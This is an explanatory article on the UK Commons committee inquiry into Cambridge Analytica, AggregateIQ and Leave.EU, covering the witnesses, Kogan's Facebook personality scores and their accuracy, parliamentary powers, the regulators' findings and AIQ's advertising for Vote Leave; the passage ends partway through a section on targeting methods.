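# The UK Commons inquiry into Cambridge Analytica, AggregateIQ and Leave.EU: evidence, disputes and conclusions

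## The inquiry, its witnesses and the companies involved

The British House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (DCMS Committee), chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, held an inquiry into disinformation from September 2017 to July 2019, at first under the title "fake news". It began with general questions about false stories on social media. During 2018 it focused increasingly on three organisations that journalists and former insiders accused of misusing personal data in political campaigns. Cambridge Analytica was a consultancy that had worked in American elections. AggregateIQ was a Canadian company that ran online advertising for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign in the UK's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. Leave.EU was a rival pro-Leave campaign. The organisations' leaders and their accusers gave evidence within a few months of each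 other and disagreed even about who had worked for whom.

### The companies and the campaigns

SCL, the British group of companies behind Cambridge Analytica, did research and communications work for political and military clients. Christopher Wylie joined SCL as research director in June 2013 and later became its best-known critic. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) of 27 March, he said that the group's projects when he joined were mainly in developing countries.

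SCL did political work in the United States under the name Cambridge Analytica, with Alexander Nix as chief executive. Wylie said that the American investor Robert Mercer owned most of Cambridge Analytica and that SCL Elections, one of the SCL companies, owned the rest. It had no employees, so clients signed with Cambridge Analytica and SCL's staff did the work. Despite the name, it had no formal relationship with the University of Cambridge, though Wylie said that several of the university's psychologists had worked with it.

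Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher, had a company called Global Science Research (GSR). It collected data from Facebook users through an app and supplied SCL with personality scores.

AggregateIQ (AIQ) built campaign software called Ripon for SCL and later worked for Vote Leave. Wylie told the committee that AIQ began as a way to employ Canadians who did not want to move to London, and that it traded as "SCL Canada". One of the inquiry's main disputes was how separate the two companies were.

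Vote Leave and Leave.EU are easy to confuse, but they were separate, competing organisations. In a UK referendum the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending and donations, can designate one lead campaign for each side, which then gets a higher spending limit and some public money. The Commission chose Vote Leave, whose director was Dominic Cummings. Leave.EU, which the businessman Arron Banks funded and for which Andy Wigmore ran communications, had also hoped to be designated. Even Collins mixed them up in November 2018, when he asked the Information Commissioner whether Banks's company Eldon Insurance had kept its data apart from "Vote Leave". The rest of his question makes it plain that he meant Leave.EU.

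### Microtargeting and the OCEAN traits

Microtargeting means using data about people to send different political messages to small groups or individuals. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) of 27 February, Nix described it as looking at voters in very small groups, ideally as individuals, and not as "homogeneous masses". He credited Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign with the important advances, so by his account the practice was neither new nor unique to his company.

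Cambridge Analytica also advertised psychographic profiling, which meant predicting people's personality traits from data about them in order to choose messages for them. It used five standard traits from psychology, whose initials spell OCEAN: openness (to new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (how orderly and self-disciplined someone is), extraversion, agreeableness (how trusting and cooperative someone is) and neuroticism (how easily someone worries).

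A fire service that wants people to fit smoke alarms could use ordinary microtargeting to send parents a picture of a child's bedroom and landlords a reminder of their legal duties. With psychographic profiling, it would first estimate people's personalities, perhaps from what they have "liked" online. It would then show a house on fire to someone with a high predicted score for neuroticism, and a checklist for testing the alarm every month to someone predicted to be conscientious. Profiling requires more inference from the data, because a record can show that a person has children, but a personality score is a prediction and may be wrong.

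### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a small cross-party group of MPs. Most, including the DCMS Committee, shadow a government department but choose their own subjects. The DCMS Committee had eleven members: five Conservative, five Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. The House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* (2016) describes the usual procedure. A committee calls for written evidence, questions witnesses (nearly always in public), and then agrees a report to the House.

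The committee's main power is to send for "persons, papers and records", so it can order people to attend and hand over documents. It rarely needs to, because most people accept an invitation. If someone ignores an order, the committee can report the matter to the House of Commons, which can issue its own order. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt, an offence against the House. A committee can also put witnesses on oath, which exposes them to prosecution for perjury, but the guide describes this as extremely rare.

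These powers have large gaps in reach and enforcement. Hannah White, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that committees can compel only people who are within the UK, and cannot compel ministers, MPs or members of the House of Lords. Kennon (2018), a former senior Commons official, writes in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* that the House last imposed a fine in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. He thinks only new legislation, with proper safeguards, could revive either penalty.

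A select committee is not a court. The members who question the witnesses also write the conclusions, no opposing lawyer cross-examines the witnesses, and the conclusions do not impose fines or remove anyone's rights. The committee can recommend that the government change the law or that a regulator investigate, and the government is expected to reply. Its conclusions about Cambridge Analytica and Leave.EU were the judgement of a group of MPs on largely unsworn evidence, so they deserve weight, but less than a court's verdict.

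Parliamentary privilege let witnesses make serious allegations to the committee without being sued. *A Practical Guide to United Kingdom Parliamentary Privilege in Judicial Review Proceedings* (Fowles, 2026) quotes the best-known statement of this privilege, Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from questioning "Debates or Proceedings in Parlyament". Witnesses cannot face civil or criminal proceedings over evidence that the committee has formally accepted, and nobody can rely on that evidence in court against another person.

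This protection mattered to Wylie because he had signed a confidentiality undertaking after leaving, and he told the members that Mercer could have him "sued into oblivion" if he broke it. However, UK Parliament's *Privilege, confidentiality and FOI for select committees* gives media interviews and social media posts as examples of what the protection does not cover, so it did not apply to what Wylie told newspapers.

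People whom a witness falsely accuses cannot sue over the statement. Wylie, for instance, repeated rumours about the death of an earlier SCL employee in Kenya. He called them "pure speculation", but the published transcript includes them. Kennon recalls that the European Court of Human Rights, when it upheld parliamentary free speech in 2002, gave a mild caution about whether Parliament offered an adequate right of reply. In practice, accused people can reply only by giving evidence to the committee themselves, which is one reason why refusals to attend mattered.

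### The course of the inquiry

The committee took up "fake news" in January 2017, according to the introduction to Taylor's interview with Collins in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. UK Parliament's official record, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, dates the inquiry itself from 15 September 2017 to 16 July 2019. The committee held its first hearing on 19 December 2017, with academics and journalists. In February 2018 its members went to Washington to question Google, Facebook and Twitter.

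The committee renamed its inquiry "Disinformation and 'fake news'" because people had begun to use "fake news" for any report they disliked. The government agreed to use the term "disinformation", which it defined as false or manipulated information deliberately created and shared to deceive people, either to cause harm or for gain.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its interim report on 29 July 2018 and its final report on 18 February 2019, both titled *Disinformation and 'fake news'*. In the final report, the committee counted 23 oral evidence sessions, 73 witnesses, over 4,350 questions and more than 170 written submissions. Six of the eleven members, two Conservative and four Labour, attended the meeting that approved the final report, and the minutes record no vote against any of its 317 paragraphs. The committee had asked the government to respond within two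 months, but the response came on 9 May, nearly three months after publication.

The sessions of 2018 that bear most directly on the three organisations were these:

| Date (2018) | Witness | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Alexander Nix | Chief executive, Cambridge Analytica |
| 27 March | Christopher Wylie | Former research director, SCL |
| 27 March | Paul-Olivier Dehaye | Social media expert |
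| 17 April | Brittany Kaiser | Former director of program development, Cambridge Analytica |
| 24 April | Aleksandr Kogan | Cambridge University researcher; ran GSR |
| 2 May | Chris Vickery | Director of cyber risk research, UpGuard (a security company) |
| 16 May | Jeff Silvester | Chief operating officer, AggregateIQ |
| 6 June | Alexander Nix | Former chief executive, Cambridge Analytica |
| 12 June | Arron Banks and Andy Wigmore | Funder and communications director, Leave.EU |
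| 6 November | Elizabeth Denham and James Dipple-Johnstone | Information Commissioner and her deputy |
| 6 November | Claire Bassett, Bob Posner and Louise Edwards | Electoral Commission |

When Nix first gave evidence, Wylie had not yet made his allegations publicly under his own name. By the time Nix appeared again, under a formal order from the committee, he had lost his post and the members had heard Wylie, Kaiser and Kogan. Vickery brought AIQ files he had found online. Two weeks later, the committee put 385 numbered questions to Silvester, more than at any other single session in the table.

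### The refusals of Zuckerberg and Cummings

Collins first wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, about the affair on 20 March 2018. Zuckerberg offered to send his chief product officer. At the hearing of 27 March, Collins replied that the committee would still like to hear from Zuckerberg himself, by video link if he preferred. Facebook's chief technical officer, Mike Schroepfer, appeared instead on 26 April. The committee tried again in the autumn, when it was assembling an "International Grand Committee" of 24 parliamentarians from nine countries. Facebook sent a vice president, Richard Allan, to that session on 27 November.

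By the committee's count, Zuckerberg had refused its invitations three times. The committee declared in its online summary, *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019), that he had "shown contempt", which was a rebuke rather than a formal finding. Zuckerberg was not a UK national or resident, and Collins later told the House that the committee could only invite him unless he visited the UK.

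Cummings was in the UK, so the committee could order him to attend. It did so after first inviting him, and on 5 June 2018 it reported to the House that he had not complied. On 7 June the House ordered him to promise by 6pm on 11 June that he would appear no later than 20 June. He did not comply, and on 28 June the House referred the matter to the Committee of Privileges, the committee of MPs that investigates alleged contempts.

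Cummings's position had some merit. The Electoral Commission was investigating Vote Leave at the time, and he cited the legal position as a reason to wait. BBC News' *Vote Leave's Dominic Cummings 'in contempt of Parliament'* reported his claim that he had offered to give evidence under oath and that MPs had ignored him. According to Collins, he also wanted the members to swear an oath and a specially formed committee to do the questioning. In the debate transcribed in Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd April 2019* (2019), the Conservative MP George Eustice argued that it was "not at all unreasonable" to ask for a date after the investigation had ended. Collins answered that Cummings was not personally under investigation, and that the committee had handled the same difficulty with Banks by leaving out the topics the Commission was examining. Collins's argument seems stronger, since the committee wanted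 to ask about data and AIQ while the Commission was looking mainly at money.

The Committee of Privileges sided with the DCMS Committee. Its report, *Conduct of Mr Dominic Cummings* (2019), published on 27 March, found that his evidence was relevant, that he had not shown a significant risk of prosecution, and that he had twice committed contempt, by defying first the committee's order and then the House's. It recommended an admonishment, a formal reprimand by resolution. The House passed the resolution on 2 April, unanimously according to Vaz's *Valerie responds to debate on Privileges report* (2019). One MP predicted that Cummings would treat it as a badge of honour, and Collins suggested that it should count against him if anyone considered him for a government post. Less than four months later Boris Johnson became prime minister and appointed him as an adviser in Downing Street. When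 an MP raised the matter, the Speaker could only confirm that the resolution existed, because such appointments were not a matter for the Chair (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2019).

The case prompted the Committee of Privileges to look for a stronger sanction. In 2021 it proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a committee's summons without reasonable excuse. According to UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation*, the Committee cut the proposed maximum sentence from two years in prison to six months after a consultation. It left the decision to the House.

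### The Information Commissioner's parallel investigation

While the MPs held their hearings, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was investigating many of the same people. Its investigation began in 2017, after *The Observer* reported that Cambridge Analytica had played a key part in both the US election and the referendum. At the time, an ICO spokesperson expressed "concerns" about the company's reported use of personal data, according to ITPro's *ICO investigates data's role in political campaigns*.

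The committee's inquiry and the ICO's investigation informed each other. Denham, the commissioner, had promised the committee a progress report before Parliament's summer break, and delivered it in July 2018 as the ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*. A companion policy paper, *Democracy Disrupted?*, came out the same month. She published her next report on the morning of 6 November 2018 and answered the committee's questions about it within hours.

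Unlike the MPs, the ICO could search premises under a warrant, demand information, issue fines and prosecute, but it could not force anyone to be interviewed. Denham said in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) of 6 November that Nix and Kogan had both refused to be interviewed under caution, although each had already answered hundreds of questions from MPs. The two men's fullest public accounts are therefore in the committee's transcripts, while the machines that could be used to check those accounts went to the ICO.

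Denham closed the investigation with a letter dated 2 October 2020 to Julian Knight MP, who had succeeded Collins as chair. Parliament published it four days later. The ICO (2020) reported that its staff had worked through 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents. Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures had still declined to be interviewed.

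## Cambridge Analytica and the claims about psychographic profiling

Cambridge Analytica depended on Kogan's company, GSR, for the part of its psychographic profiling that relied on Facebook. Kogan, Wylie and Nix all told MPs about the project but disagreed about who had held the data and whether it was useful.

### How Kogan produced the scores

In early 2014 Kogan introduced Wylie to David Stillwell, a Cambridge psychologist who owned myPersonality, a large collection of Facebook users' personality data. Stillwell refused to sell it because he had told the users that it was for academic work. He and a colleague, Michal Kosinski, then offered to run new data through their existing model for $500,000. Wylie remembered that they also demanded half the royalties. SCL thought this was too much for an experiment, and Kogan took on the modelling as well as the data collection.

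He set up GSR with another psychologist, Joseph Chancellor, and signed a contract with SCL Elections in June 2014. Kogan (2018), in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, and in his answers to MPs, described the work that followed:

1. In the summer of 2014 the survey company Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people in the United States to answer a questionnaire. They received three or four dollars each, and SCL paid the bill of about $800,000.
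2. As part of the survey, each person logged in to Facebook through Kogan's app. This gave GSR the person's name, birth date, location and gender, and the pages that he or she had "liked". It also gave GSR the same details about the person's friends, unless their privacy settings prevented it.
3. Kogan and Chancellor compared the survey answers with the likes, and built a statistical model of which likes went with which traits.
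4. They applied the model to the friends, who had not answered any survey, and so obtained predicted scores for them on the five OCEAN traits.
5. GSR sent SCL the scores in password-protected files, together with the names, locations and other basic details.

SCL still had to find these people outside Facebook. Wylie said the first small trial tested whether SCL could match a "John Smith" in the data to a particular John Smith on the electoral register. A larger trial with 10,000 app users in late May tested whether Kogan could collect data quickly enough. Once SCL had matched a score to a voter, a campaign could use software such as Ripon to choose a message for that voter.

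The contract covered 11 states, for which Kogan remembered delivering scores on two or three million people. SCL then asked for scores for the rest of the country and paid GSR £230,000 for this second batch, which arrived in early 2015. Kogan said he took no salary and that his reward for the first stage was keeping the data.

Sources differ on how many profiles were involved. Newspapers first reported that the app had collected 50 million. Wylie told MPs that journalists had chosen this figure because they had documents to support it, and that he remembered a substantially higher one. Facebook later estimated up to 87 million, and Silicon UK's *Former Cambridge Analytica CEO Nix Grilled By MPs* gives that number. Kogan told the committee that he gave SCL data on 30 million people. These figures can be reconciled, because GSR collected more data than it passed on. Kogan estimated that participants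 had 200 to 300 friends on average, so 200,000 to 300,000 participants would have exposed the data of between 40 million and 90 million friends, before allowing for duplicates.

The participants had formally agreed to terms that allowed GSR to sell their data and use it "for any purpose", but the terms described the purpose as research and did not mention politics. Kogan said that Wylie had supplied the terms, and conceded that he should have insisted on adding politics. He also pointed out that hardly anyone reads such terms. The participants' friends had no reason to read them. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who gave evidence alongside Wylie, said Facebook's position was a "legal fiction of consent", in which users who left their settings open had let their friends consent for them.

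### Who held the Facebook data

On 27 February 2018, a month before Wylie's hearing, Nix told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that "we do not have Facebook data". He said his company used Facebook only to place adverts and run surveys, and that Facebook had no mechanism for giving outside firms its users' data, even with the users' consent. When Collins asked about GSR, Nix replied that GSR had done some research in 2014 which "proved to be fruitless", and denied that it had supplied any data. He said Cambridge Analytica's work was no different from what the advertising industry did for commercial brands.

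Wylie contradicted nearly all of this. He told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Kogan's data was the company's "foundational dataset", from which it had developed its algorithms, and that the project had cost at least $1 million. He also handed over a contract, signed by Nix and Kogan, that referred to an app for harvesting data from Facebook users and their friends. Kogan called Nix's denial that GSR had supplied data a "total fabrication" when Collins read it to him, and agreed that Nix had lied.

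Nix returned on 6 June and changed his answer. According to News Sniffer, a site that archives news reports, he said he had thought Collins was asking only whether the company still had GSR's data. After reading the transcript, he realised Collins was also asking whether it had ever held any, and "clearly the answer should have been yes". He added that he had little to gain by hiding the transfer, because *The Guardian* had reported it in December 2015. He stood by his statement that the company did not have Facebook data, saying it had deleted GSR's data at Facebook's request.

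This explanation is only partly convincing. Collins's first question, whether any of the company's data "comes from" GSR, was in the present tense, and Nix could have misunderstood it. But Collins then asked whether GSR had "not supplied you with data or information", and Nix said no. That question is hard to read as only about what the company held in 2018.

Nix did not withdraw the word "fruitless". He told the committee in June that the data had been less useful than Facebook's own advertising algorithms, and referred it to Kogan's evidence for the reasons. Paul Farrelly, a Labour member, objected that the company had used the data in its American work. SCL's second order also casts doubt on Nix's claim. After receiving the scores for 11 states, SCL paid £230,000 for more, which suggests that its managers thought them worth having at the time, though they may have changed their minds later.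 Kogan had heard secondhand that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was unhappy with what SCL gave it.

A separate dispute concerned Wylie. Kogan said that SCL never received the full Facebook data. By his account, it received the basic details and the scores. In 2015 it also received a record of who was friends with whom and of the likes for about 500 pages that SCL had chosen, or about 4% of each friend's likes. Kogan said that the full set of likes went to Eunoia, a company Wylie set up after leaving SCL, in exchange for commercial data that Wylie never delivered, and that GSR then told Eunoia to destroy its copy.

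When Wylie gave evidence, four weeks before Kogan made this charge, members asked him about his own access to the data. He said that he had had "the same data" as Cambridge Analytica, had done no work for clients with it, and had deleted it in 2015 after Kogan asked him not to use it. Facebook asked him to confirm the deletion in 2016. Both men therefore said that Wylie had held the data, but they disagreed about whether SCL had held as much. In her letter of October 2020, Denham reported evidence that staff at both SCL and Eunoia had received data. She also found data in various personal Gmail accounts and on servers, "with little thought for effective security measures", and could not always tell whether it had come from Kogan's app.

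### How accurate the scores were

Kogan's most damaging evidence was that his own personality scores were inaccurate. He estimated that they were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. He wrote that they were better than a random guess but worse than assuming that everybody was average on every trait.

A rough calculation suggests how often the predictions were right for a single trait. Suppose, for illustration, that all five traits were equally easy to predict and that success on one had no bearing on the others. If the chance of getting each trait right was 40%, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and the chance of getting all five wrong would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which is reasonably close to Kogan's 6%. On these assumptions, about two in five of the individual predictions were right.

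Kogan did not define "right" in his statement or in his answers at the hearing. He brought slides to explain the statistics, but Collins was short of time and took them as written evidence. "Right" can hardly have meant placing someone in the correct half of the population, because a coin toss would do that 50% of the time and would get all five traits right for about 3% of people, compared with Kogan's 1%. If he instead divided people into three equal groups (low, middle and high), guessing would succeed a third of the time, and 40% would be slightly better than chance.

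Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the accuracy of his personality scores could be compared to guessing Americans' ages. Random guesses would be off by about 27 years on average, and guessing 41, the national average, for everyone would be off by 19. Predictions as accurate as his scores would be off by 18, but only because they would make most people middle-aged. Correcting them to include realistic numbers of young and old people would raise the error to 22 years. This explains how the scores could be worse than assuming that everyone is average. Predictions that cluster in the middle are also little help to a campaign that wants to find unusually anxious or unusually outgoing people.

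The scores may still have had some value for advertising, because an advertiser can be wrong about most individuals and still gain if its list contains more of the right people than a random one would. Kogan's better argument was that Facebook already offered a cheaper method. A campaign could give 10,000 people a personality test, take the email addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted, and ask Facebook to find similar users. Facebook would search its whole user base and draw on far more than page likes, whereas GSR's scores covered about 15% of the population. Kogan said the value of his work to SCL for running Facebook adverts had been "literally, nothing".

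Collins was sceptical and asked how Kogan had come to sell SCL something he now considered worthless. Kogan answered that SCL had only asked for a way to measure many people's personalities and had never mentioned Facebook adverts. He had an obvious reason to play down the data, since Facebook was publicly accusing him of fraud. But unlike Nix or Wylie, he gave specific figures that another statistician could check. His figures cover only GSR's scores, which SCL combined with other data.

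### Whether personality targeting persuades people

Even a perfect personality score is useful to a campaign only if people respond better to messages that suit their personality. Wylie told the committee that people who score high on both openness and neuroticism are more prone to conspiratorial thinking, because they are open enough to make unlikely connections and anxious enough to keep clicking. He said a campaign could find such people and surround them with stories that the mainstream media did not carry, such as a rumour that Obama had moved troops into Texas because he planned to stay for a third term. These early adopters would then spread the idea to others. Wylie said the company used this tactic routinely, but he gave the committee no measure of how many people had changed their minds.

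Collins reminded Nix of a presentation in which Nix had shown an advert from the Cruz campaign. The advert promoted gun rights by playing on a woman's fear of being attacked at home. Nix accepted that it appealed to fear, but denied that this was fearmongering. He also said that the company had not used psychographics for Donald Trump because it had joined that campaign only about five and a half months before polling day. Collins found it strange that the firm would leave out its main selling point. Kogan, who was not an ally of Nix, also thought it unlikely that Trump's campaign had used his data, although he had no direct knowledge. These hearings therefore offer little support for the popular claim that personality profiling won Trump the presidency.

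Academic research at first gave the claims more support. In 2017 Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell published *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. Kosinski and Stillwell were the psychologists whom SCL had found too expensive. The team ran Facebook adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people, and matched the wording to the audience's likely extraversion or openness. Matched adverts drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But the adverts were for products such as cosmetics and puzzle games, and selling someone a game is much easier than changing a vote. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's system, rather than chance, had decided which users saw which advert, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

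Later experiments have directly tested political messages written by language models. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with chatbots, across 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments to the participant added less than one percentage point to the change in attitudes. Training a model specifically to persuade made much more difference, raising its effect by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%.

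*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported a more worrying result. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, it had no clear advantage over a human. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is far larger and compares personalised and ordinary messages from the same models, so it is probably the better guide to what personalisation adds.

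In both experiments, participants supplied their own personal details, and the model could adapt its arguments during the conversation. Cambridge Analytica relied on noisy guesses about personality, and its adverts could not adapt to a person's replies. It would be surprising if personalisation had helped it more than it helped these models.

Experiments on individuals could miss the effect of rumours spreading between people. Dehaye told the committee that the debate had concentrated too much on whether a profile could change one person's vote. He thought that spreading a rumour through a network was probably easier, and that only Facebook had the data to investigate whether Cambridge Analytica had done it.

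### Facebook's responsibility and the law on inferred data

The committee's final report concluded that Facebook's policies had "facilitated" the scandal, and that the scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied with its earlier privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.

Kogan's evidence supports much of this. For years, Facebook offered developers access to data on users' friends as a core feature. When it restricted that access in 2014, existing apps had another year under the old rules. Kogan changed his app's name and terms from academic to commercial just by saving the new version. The new terms claimed a right to sell the data, and they stayed up for at least a year and a half without objection from Facebook. After *The Guardian*'s article in December 2015, Facebook asked the people who held the data to delete it and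 accepted their assurances that they had. Kogan said Facebook took no steps to check his assurance.

Facebook had a written policy against passing on data in this way. Kogan admitted that his actions were inconsistent with its wording, but argued that a rule Facebook never enforced was not really its policy. If Facebook never enforced the rule, that is a stronger reason to criticise the company than to excuse Kogan.

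The committee also recommended that the law should protect inferred data as strongly as personal information. Inferred data is information worked out about a person, like GSR's scores, rather than supplied by them. UK law already defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A predicted neuroticism score stored next to someone's name fits that definition, even if the score is wrong.

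The model that produced the score is a harder case, because it may consist only of statistical relationships and contain no names. Wylie compared it to an English translation of a French book, which preserves what the book said even if the French copy is destroyed. Cambridge Analytica could similarly have deleted Kogan's data and kept most of its value. The committee therefore asked the government to study how privacy law could also cover such models, particularly in political campaigns. The committee could make both recommendations without deciding whether the profiling had changed anyone's vote.

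### What the regulators found and did

Denham's letter of October 2020 supports a fairly modest view of the company's technology. The ICO found that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had bought large amounts of commercial data, by one estimate over 130 billion data points, mostly about American voters. They combined this with the information from Kogan and built their models mainly with "off the shelf" tools. Some of their own staff were worried by the leaders' public claims about the company's impact.

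Some readers took the letter as an acquittal. The headline of the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), for example, goes too far. Denham confirmed her earlier view that the company's data practices were poor, and wrote that she would probably have taken further action if it had stayed in business. A company can also use ordinary tools to process improperly obtained data. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), by a former member of the sub-committee on disinformation, complained that the letter was too narrow and left out more recent questions about data targeting, such as reports that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting.

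The ICO prosecuted SCL Elections over its handling of a request from an American voter. David Carroll, an associate professor of media design, had asked the company what data it held about him. He could use British law because SCL processed Americans' data in the UK. The company sent him some rankings of his political views. The MP Rebecca Pow put it to Nix that Carroll had received nothing to show where the company had obtained its information. The ICO ordered SCL Elections to deal with the request properly, and prosecuted when it failed. In January 2019 a magistrates' court fined the company, which was by then in administration, £15,000, although Denham's 2020 letter gives the sum as £18,000.

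The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law in force at the time of the events, for a lack of transparency and failures of security. Facebook appealed but withdrew the appeal under a settlement in which it admitted no liability, so no tribunal ruled on whether the ICO's case was right. Facebook paid the fine in full on 4 November 2019.

Nix agreed in 2020 not to serve as a company director for seven years, after the ICO had referred SCL's conduct to the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates the directors of failed companies. The grounds were SCL's offers of unethical services to prospective clients, including bribery stings and "honey traps", and not the Facebook data. Channel 4 had secretly filmed Nix talking about such methods to a reporter posing as a client. In June 2018 Nix told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he had exaggerated to win a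 contract, and that his remark about using Ukrainian women was "just a lie to impress" the people he was talking to.

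## AggregateIQ and its work for Vote Leave

AIQ had worked for SCL in the United States before it worked for Vote Leave, and the hearings often treated the first job as evidence about the second. But the claim that AIQ was SCL's Canadian office is separate from the claim that it helped Vote Leave get round its spending limit, and either could be true without the other.

### How close AIQ was to SCL

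Wylie told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that AIQ was "like a franchise" of SCL. He handed over an internal staff list that put AIQ's people under "SCL Canada", and said that AIQ had licensed its intellectual property to the group. In his view, the separate name was useful because American law restricts coordination between campaigns, and invoices from several companies make the paperwork look compliant even if one team does all the work. AIQ said on its website that it had always been Canadian owned and had never been part of SCL. Wylie called this "weasel words" but accepted that it was technically true.

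Jeff Silvester, who founded AIQ with Zack Massingham, gave the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee a different account. He said that AIQ and SCL had no directors, employees or owners in common, and that the founders had never considered moving to London. He said SCL had asked them in 2014 to create an "SCL Canada" and they had declined, but he could not explain why SCL's website had listed Massingham's phone number under that name. He said the intellectual property agreement was standard because SCL was paying for the software and would own it.

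Silvester estimated that SCL had provided about 80% of AIQ's revenue from 2013 to mid-2015. Collins said that SCL "was paying the mortgage". Silvester replied that losing SCL would have hurt, but that AIQ had other clients and would have survived.

Wylie and Silvester also disagreed about an election in Nigeria. Wylie accused AIQ of distributing videos of killings to frighten voters. Silvester said that SCL had sent AIQ a disturbing video and that AIQ had refused to run it. If he is right, AIQ was independent enough to refuse its largest client, though it went on working for SCL.

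AIQ's main product for SCL was Ripon. Silvester described it as a tool for keeping track of voters, in which campaign workers could record whom they had visited or phoned and what each person had said. Each voter's record also held SCL's personality scores, which were five numbers between zero and one. Silvester insisted that AIQ never saw Kogan's raw Facebook data, but conceded it was "theoretically possible" that the scores came from it. Wylie thought it "farcical" to suggest that AIQ had built the software without access to the data. Both could be partly right, because software that picks out anxious voters needs their neuroticism scores but not the Facebook likes used to calculate them.

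### The files that Vickery found

In March 2018 Chris Vickery, the UpGuard researcher, found a script that an SCL developer had left on a public website. Its header named an AIQ developer, and Vickery traced it to AIQ's own code repository, which AIQ had failed to secure. He downloaded over 20,000 folders and 113,000 files and gave them to the committee. The committee passed them to the ICO and commissioned a communications agency, 89up, to analyse them.

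The files supported part of Wylie's account. According to the final report of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, AIQ had imported the original Ripon project from a web address registered to Nix. Stray debugging logs recorded the import of data that included OCEAN scores. Silvester told Canadian MPs that these scores had come from Cambridge Analytica.

The store also contained passwords, some of which opened "The Database of Truth", a system that combined voter records from the Republican National Committee, Ted Cruz's campaign and other sources. Vickery said that anyone who found the passwords could have accessed the private details of millions of people. Silvester blamed careless backups, saying his developers had sometimes copied a whole server when they meant to copy only its code.

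Vickery suspected that the store had been left open deliberately. Guernsey Press (2018) reported that he could not prove outright that the Brexit campaigns had collaborated, but thought an open store would be "a smart way to do it" while keeping "plausible deniability". Silvester answered that this would be very inefficient, and that AIQ's logs would show who had used the store. So far the logs listed only AIQ's staff, Vickery and a journalist. Carelessness is the simpler explanation, and Vickery offered no record of another campaign using the files.

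Some of the tools in the store have little to do with the referendum. One could collect LinkedIn profiles, and a file stored beside it covered 92,000 people. AIQ's lawyers said that the tool only opened profiles, so that it looked as if a local candidate had viewed them, and that AIQ had never deployed it. Judging by a log, somebody did run it in October 2017, sixteen months after the vote.

The committee concluded that AIQ, SCL and Cambridge Analytica had a closer relationship than an ordinary contractual one. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) also described a "permeability" between the companies. In October 2014, for example, SCL Elections had paid Facebook about $270,000 for an AIQ advertising account. But the ICO had no evidence that AIQ was anything other than a separate legal entity, and found no unlawful activity involving UK citizens'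 data in AIQ's work for SCL. These conclusions are compatible because AIQ was legally independent, but for about two years depended on one client and shared systems with it.

### Adverts, audiences and a football competition

Mark Gettleson, who had briefly worked for SCL and knew Wylie, introduced AIQ to Vote Leave's digital director around the end of March 2016. The Electoral Commission designated Vote Leave as the official Leave campaign on 13 April, and AIQ's adverts were running within days. By then AIQ had only some website work left to do for SCL's American client, and that work ended in early May.

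Wylie found the speed suspicious. He had met Cummings in November 2015 and thought Vote Leave had no data then, so he asked how AIQ could have built a large targeting operation in two months. Silvester answered that placing adverts on Facebook is quick and that Vote Leave already had its messages and graphics. He also said the data came from Vote Leave.

Three other pro-Leave groups hired AIQ late in the campaign: BeLeave, a youth campaign run by a student called Darren Grimes; Veterans for Britain; and Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). Silvester gave these approximate payments:

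| Campaign | Paid to AIQ |
|---|---|
| Vote Leave | £2.9 million |
| BeLeave | £625,000 |
| Veterans for Britain | £100,000 |
| DUP | £32,000 |

AIQ created 2,823 Facebook adverts for the four groups, including 2,529 for Vote Leave. Many never appeared; the ICO found that Vote Leave ran 1,034.

Facebook let AIQ choose who saw an advert in several ways. The simplest was to specify an age range, a place and some interests. For a custom audience, AIQ could upload a list of email addresses, and Facebook would show the advert to users who had registered with them. A custom audience could also consist of people who had visited a particular website, whom Facebook recognised through a small piece of code on the page. AIQ could also ask for a "lookalike" audience of similar users, which Kogan had thought more useful than his own scores.

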